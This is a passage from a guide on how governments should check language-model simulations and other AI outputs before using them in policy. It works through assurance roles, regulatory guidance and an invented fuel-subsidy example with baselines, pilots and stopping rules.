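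The table is based more on cases like these than on experiments in which every kind of reviewer checked the same faulty report. A ministry could run such an experiment by inserting errors into its own reports. South Africa's withdrawn AI policy would be a poor test, because newer models may have been trained on coverage of its invented references.

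## What checks should an output pass before it informs a decision?

Once a ministry has chosen its reviewers, it has to decide what they check, in what order, and which findings would stop it using the output. In an invented example, a finance ministry spends $3 billion a year to keep petrol and diesel at 60 cents a litre when the fuel costs 90 cents. An official uses an AI simulation, in which language models play the households, bus companies and shopkeepers, to see what would happen if the subsidy ended. It estimates that each household in the poorest fifth would pay an extra $11 a month. There are 2 million such households, so each dollar of monthly compensation per household would cost $24 million a year.

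### Four roles and a log

The AQuA Book, which grew out of the Macpherson review, divides the work among four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and states its purpose. The analyst designs it, carries it out and tests it. The assurer reviews those tests, adds others and reports errors. The approver looks at the work of both and confirms that the analysis has been checked enough. In the fuel case, these might be the official in charge of the subsidy, the team running the simulation, a modeller from another team and the ministry's chief economist.

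One person can fill several roles in a quick job, but the Government Analysis Function always requires the analyst and the assurer to be different people. An analyst who has mistaken a monthly figure for a weekly one will probably make the same mistake when checking it. The assurer may still work for the same ministry as the commissioner and could hesitate to contradict a minister who has already announced the policy. For riskier work, the ministry can borrow a reviewer from another department or a university.

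How much checking an output needs depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A new method needs more checking, as does an analysis that affects the public or that a decision depends on heavily. If the risk is high, the ministry should add checks, and if the checks can't reduce the risk, it should consider dropping the analysis. The Government Analysis Function notes that analysts can rarely reduce the harm an error would do, so they have to make errors less likely. The officials who commission the analysis can also reduce the harm, for example by paying households more if they doubt the $11.

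The analyst also keeps an assumptions log. Each entry describes an assumption, how reliable it is, how much it affects the result, when and why somebody made it, and who approved it. Separate logs cover the data and the decisions. Black-box models need extra work at each stage:

| Stage | Extra work for a black-box model |
|---|---|
| Scoping | The commissioner and analyst discuss whether such a model suits the problem, what the legal and ethical risks are, and whether staff have the skills to use it. |
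| Design | The analyst defines the prediction, examines the data (including what a ready-made model learned from), keeps some data back for a final test, and considers automatic checks for odd behaviour. |
| Analysis | The analyst runs the planned tests and makes sure the automatic checks work, sometimes in live use. |
| Delivery | The approver signs off the risks, and the commissioner may get regular reports on whether the model still performs well. |

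Analysts can rarely examine a language model's training data, so they have to rely more on testing its output.

### Other official guidance in late 2026

British officials who test software have written a companion framework for AI systems, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, released in beta in June 2025 (Central Digital and Data Office, *How do we test and assure AI in Government?*, blog post, 2025). The framework separates testing the whole system from evaluating the model inside it. In the fuel case, system testing should reveal that the feed of pump prices stopped updating in March, and model evaluation should reveal that the simulated bus companies raise fares too little. Teams set performance targets at the start and test again whenever the model or its data change. Departments can adapt the framework as they like, so it is weaker than the AQuA Book's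 mandatory rules.

The Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 version. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning review by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. The AQuA Book is less explicit about standing, which matters because a minister's office could otherwise ignore the faults an assurer finds. The American guidance also recommends comparing a model's output with what happened, and checking whether several models rely on the same data or assumptions.

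But this guidance excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence), because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it, so Robodebt's income averaging would probably not have counted as a model.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that conventional validation may not be enough for systems that change often and can give different answers to similar prompts. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for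 Generative and Agentic Systems* describes four illustrative risk tiers, based on the possible consequences of a system's errors and how independently it acts. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Ranking systems this way is better than ranking them by technical complexity, and would have put Robodebt near the top.

Neither American document creates an enforceable duty, but regulators can act against a bank whose poor use of models is unsafe or breaks the law.

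### Three preconditions for simulating people

An accurate simulation can still do harm. If it correctly predicts which districts would protest against higher fuel prices, the government could use the prediction to compensate those districts or to send in police beforehand. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) therefore proposes three conditions that language-model simulations should meet before they inform consequential decisions.

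Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, because past discrimination shapes the historical data. If banks used to refuse loans to a minority, for example, the records will show few borrowers from that group, and a simulation may reproduce this as if the group preferred not to borrow. Luo and colleagues would not give such a simulation a significant role unless its developers have compared it with what members of the group report, worked with them to produce the data used to adjust it, and stated which differences within the group it can't capture. Otherwise, officials should use it only for other populations and state this limit prominently in the policy record.

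The second check is participation by the people the policy affects. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should get the results in plain language with a formal chance to dispute them. A market trader might point out that bus drivers charge extra for each sack of vegetables, a charge missing from the ministry's fare data.

The third is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The commissioner should not control the validation, a stricter requirement than the British rule. The people affected need a way to contest how officials use the results. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulation, and to keep updating those reports with its successes and failures in use.

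Luo and colleagues argue for these conditions but don't measure whether they make simulations more accurate. One condition is too strict because it counts any divergence between a simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People can also misjudge what they spend on buses, so a divergence is a good reason to collect data on actual fares.

### The case for wider use

Ministers also make bad policy without AI. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert (2026) describes watching a few men in Downing Street write a policy overnight for announcement in the morning. She argues that governments should use new tools, and her main example is a British reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and tied their pay to reoffending, without a pilot. Reoffending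 figures took two years to arrive and could not be attributed to particular companies. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Gilbert sees the deeper problem as the lack of any early signal that someone needed to step in.

Mulgan wants every ministry to publish a "knowledge twin", an account of what it believes causes what. Staff would update it with new data and their own practical knowledge, relying heavily on government language models to combine the material. Independent institutes already scrutinise a government's tax and spending assumptions, and he would like other ministries' assumptions to get the same scrutiny. In a knowledge twin on fuel, for example, the ministry would state how much it expects bus fares to rise, and bus companies could publicly dispute the figure.

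Both sides want assumptions stated openly, but they disagree about what an untested tool would replace. Gilbert and Mulgan compare AI with decisions that ministers already make on little evidence, so even an imperfect tool might be an improvement. Luo and colleagues fear that a simulation will replace political argument. Whether taxpayers or poor households should bear the cost of higher fuel prices is a question of values, and a figure of $11 can make it look like a settled technical question.

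Gilbert's example supports early testing more than AI, because a pilot and a faster measure of results would have helped with or without a language model. The example also supports what Luo and colleagues say about participation, since probation staff objected to the reform and, according to Gilbert, anyone working in the field could have explained why it would fail. A ministry could start publishing its causal claims now, since outsiders can challenge them one at a time, but a simulation that sets payments needs much more testing before it is used.

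### The fuel subsidy: question, baseline and past reforms

"What happens if the subsidy ends?" is too vague to test. After talking to some of the affected households, the ministry rewrites the question: if the pump price rises from 60 to 90 cents on 1 July, how much more per month will a household in the poorest fifth need, over the next six months, to buy what it buys now? The ministry will use the answer to set a cash payment, and writes down that an error of more than $2 would be too large. It also rules out using the simulation to decide whether to end the subsidy. Officials who can't name a decision the answer would change should use the simulation only to suggest questions.

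As a baseline, an analyst assumes that sellers pass on the whole increase in their fuel costs. A poor household would then pay $3 more for its own fuel, $5 more for buses and $6 more for food, or $14 in total. The simulation's estimate is $3 lower, a difference worth $72 million a year. If the two estimates had been only 20 cents apart, the ministry could have used the baseline instead of the simulation.

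Next, the ministry tests the simulation on past reforms. Suppose eight other countries have cut fuel subsidies and kept good price records. When the simulation is given only information from before each cut, its average error is $1.75, compared with $2.75 for the baseline, and it is closer in six of the eight countries. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each method were equally likely to be closer in any country, the simulation would still be closer in at least six about one time in seven. Governments may have cut their subsidies during economic crises, so the analyst also has to compare each country with similar ones that kept theirs.

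The simulation is off by about $1 in the five countries where companies run the buses, but it is about $3 too low in the three where drivers own their minibuses. Three countries aren't many, but estimates that are too low would leave poor families short, so the ministry limits the simulation to regions with company-run buses and plans to pay the baseline amount elsewhere. It would have rejected the simulation altogether if the baseline had been as accurate, or if the good results had all come from reforms before the language model's training cutoff.

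### The fuel subsidy: rebuild and stress tests

A second team receives the data and a written description of the method, but not the first team's answer. It builds its own version with a language model from another company and gets $14. This differs from the first team's figure by more than the $2 limit, so the ministry can't use either figure until someone explains the gap. The gap arose because the first team assumed that cities would freeze bus fares for three months, which was recorded in the assumptions log but left out of the written description.

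| Extra monthly cost per household | Own fuel | Buses | Food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no fare freeze | $3 | $5 | $6 | $14 |
| Simulation, months 1–3 (fares frozen) | $3 | $0 | $6 | $9 |
| Simulation, months 4–6 | $3 | $4 | $6 | $13 |
| Simulation, six-month average | $3 | $2 | $6 | $11 |

A flat payment of $11, the average, would leave families $2 short every month once the freeze ended, so the ministry should pay $9 during the freeze and $13 afterwards. If the cities won't confirm the freeze in writing, the ministry can't use the $9 figure.

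The freeze also accounts for most of the simulation's apparent advantage, and it can be added to the baseline with a spreadsheet. With the freeze included, the baseline gives $9 and then $14. The simulation adds only the claim that bus companies will absorb a fifth of their extra costs, which makes a difference of $1 a month from the fourth month. The ministry should repeat the test on the eight past reforms with any fare freezes included in the baseline. If the simulation no longer does better than the baseline, the ministry should use the baseline.

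If the simulation still performs best, the analyst runs a multiverse analysis, repeating it with different language models, prompt wordings and other defensible choices. If changing the prompt layout moved the estimate by more than $2, the ministry would not use it. Where the result depends on what households say they would do, the ministry also surveys a sample of real households and uses their answers to correct the simulated ones.

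The analyst also has to vary conditions outside the simulation. Without a subsidy, the pump price will follow the world price. If fuel costs $1.08 a litre instead of 90 cents, the price rises by 48 cents rather than 30, and the $13 becomes about $21. That $8 difference is far larger than the $1 in dispute over bus companies. The ministry should therefore tie the payment to the pump price rather than fix it in advance.

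### The fuel subsidy: forecast, pilot and stopping rule

Before trying the policy anywhere, the ministry registers a dated forecast for each pilot region, with a range and the baseline's forecast for comparison. If the analysts can't commit to a range, the simulation isn't ready. The two forecasts are the same for the first three months. In the fourth, bus trips that now cost a poor household $15 a month should cost $19 according to the simulation and $20 according to the baseline. Anybody can check these forecasts by looking up the fares.

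If the ministry publishes the forecast, a bus company that reads "$19" may decide that passengers will accept that amount. The Government Analysis Function lets departments leave a model off their public lists if knowing about it might change people's behaviour. The ministry could file the forecast with the national auditor and publish it after the pilot.

The ministry then chooses three of the regions with company-run buses by lot and raises the fuel price there. Drivers near a boundary will fill up in the next region, which could make the reform look cheaper than it is, so the ministry also tracks sales at stations on both sides. Lorries that bring in food can also buy fuel elsewhere, so the pilot is a fair test of the bus fares but a poor test of the $6 estimate for food. That estimate stays provisional even if the pilot goes well. If costs exceed the forecast by more than $2 in two of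 the three regions, the ministry doesn't extend the reform.

The ministry writes its stopping rules before the launch and names someone with the power to apply them. If the measured cost exceeds the payment by more than $2 for two months in a row, the payment goes up and no new region joins. If the simulation's errors over six months are larger than the baseline's, the ministry stops using the simulation. Any new version of the language model is tested again on the past reforms before anyone relies on it. These rules can work because price data arrive every month, unlike the probation companies' reoffending figures.

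### Suggesting questions and deciding spending

The ministry needs very few of these checks if it only uses the simulation to find groups that officials have forgotten. The simulation might suggest fishing crews and school-bus operators, and a few phone calls would show whether they have a problem. Officials still shouldn't assume that the list is complete. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a similar small experiment, in which a language model drafted a strategy for reducing violent crime, virtual stakeholders criticised it, and the model revised it over several rounds. The draft was more detailed and closer to the evidence than the answer to a single request, but RAND considers such drafts fit only to start a discussion.

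A program that sets each family's payment and sends the money needs the full sequence of checks, plus a legal check and a way to appeal, even if its arithmetic is simple. Its human reviewer needs the knowledge, information, authority and time to stop a payment, and just clicking "approve" doesn't count as review. The OCC's examiners look for the same things in banks.

A tool meant for one use can end up serving the other. Somebody preparing the budget may copy the $11 from brainstorming notes into a spending table. The figure then needs validation for its new purpose before the table goes to the minister.

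### When a consultancy runs the simulation

A ministry that buys the analysis from an outside firm remains accountable for its quality. The Government Analysis Function allows the firm to act as analyst, assurer and approver at once, but for a decision of this size the ministry should keep the assurer and approver roles or give them to someone other than the firm.

Deloitte's faulty reports in Australia and Canada are an obvious reason for contracts to require consultants to disclose where they used AI. Readers need more than this warning to check the work, so the contract should also entitle the ministry to the data, code, prompts, logs and sources, and the name and version of the language model. The National Law Review lists other points for banks to consider in their contracts with AI suppliers: who is responsible for errors, whether the supplier must give notice before changing the model,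 and whether the bank can test the system or stop using it.

Even when a supplier won't reveal how its model works, the Federal Reserve recommends validating the product and comparing its output with real outcomes. If a firm won't let an outside team run its simulation on the eight past reforms, the ministry has good reason not to use its figures.

### When there are only ten days

If the currency collapses and the ministry can pay for only ten more days of fuel, it has no time for a second team or a pilot. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts who are short of time to address the greatest risks first, tell whoever commissioned the analysis which risks remain, and state its known limits in writing. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, and suggests restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

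Ten days is enough to write down the question, calculate the baseline and have a second person check the arithmetic and units. The ministry should then pay every poor household the baseline $14, not the simulation's $11. If $11 was right, paying $3 too much for six months costs $36 million, while ending the subsidy saves about $1.5 billion over the same period. If $11 was too low, poor households won't lose money because of the error. The payment should still rise with the pump price, because a falling currency makes imported fuel more expensive.

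Emergency figures can easily become permanent, so the ministry should also set a date after which nobody may use the $14 figure (the AQuA Book calls this a "sunset date"). The analysts have until then to finish the checks they skipped.
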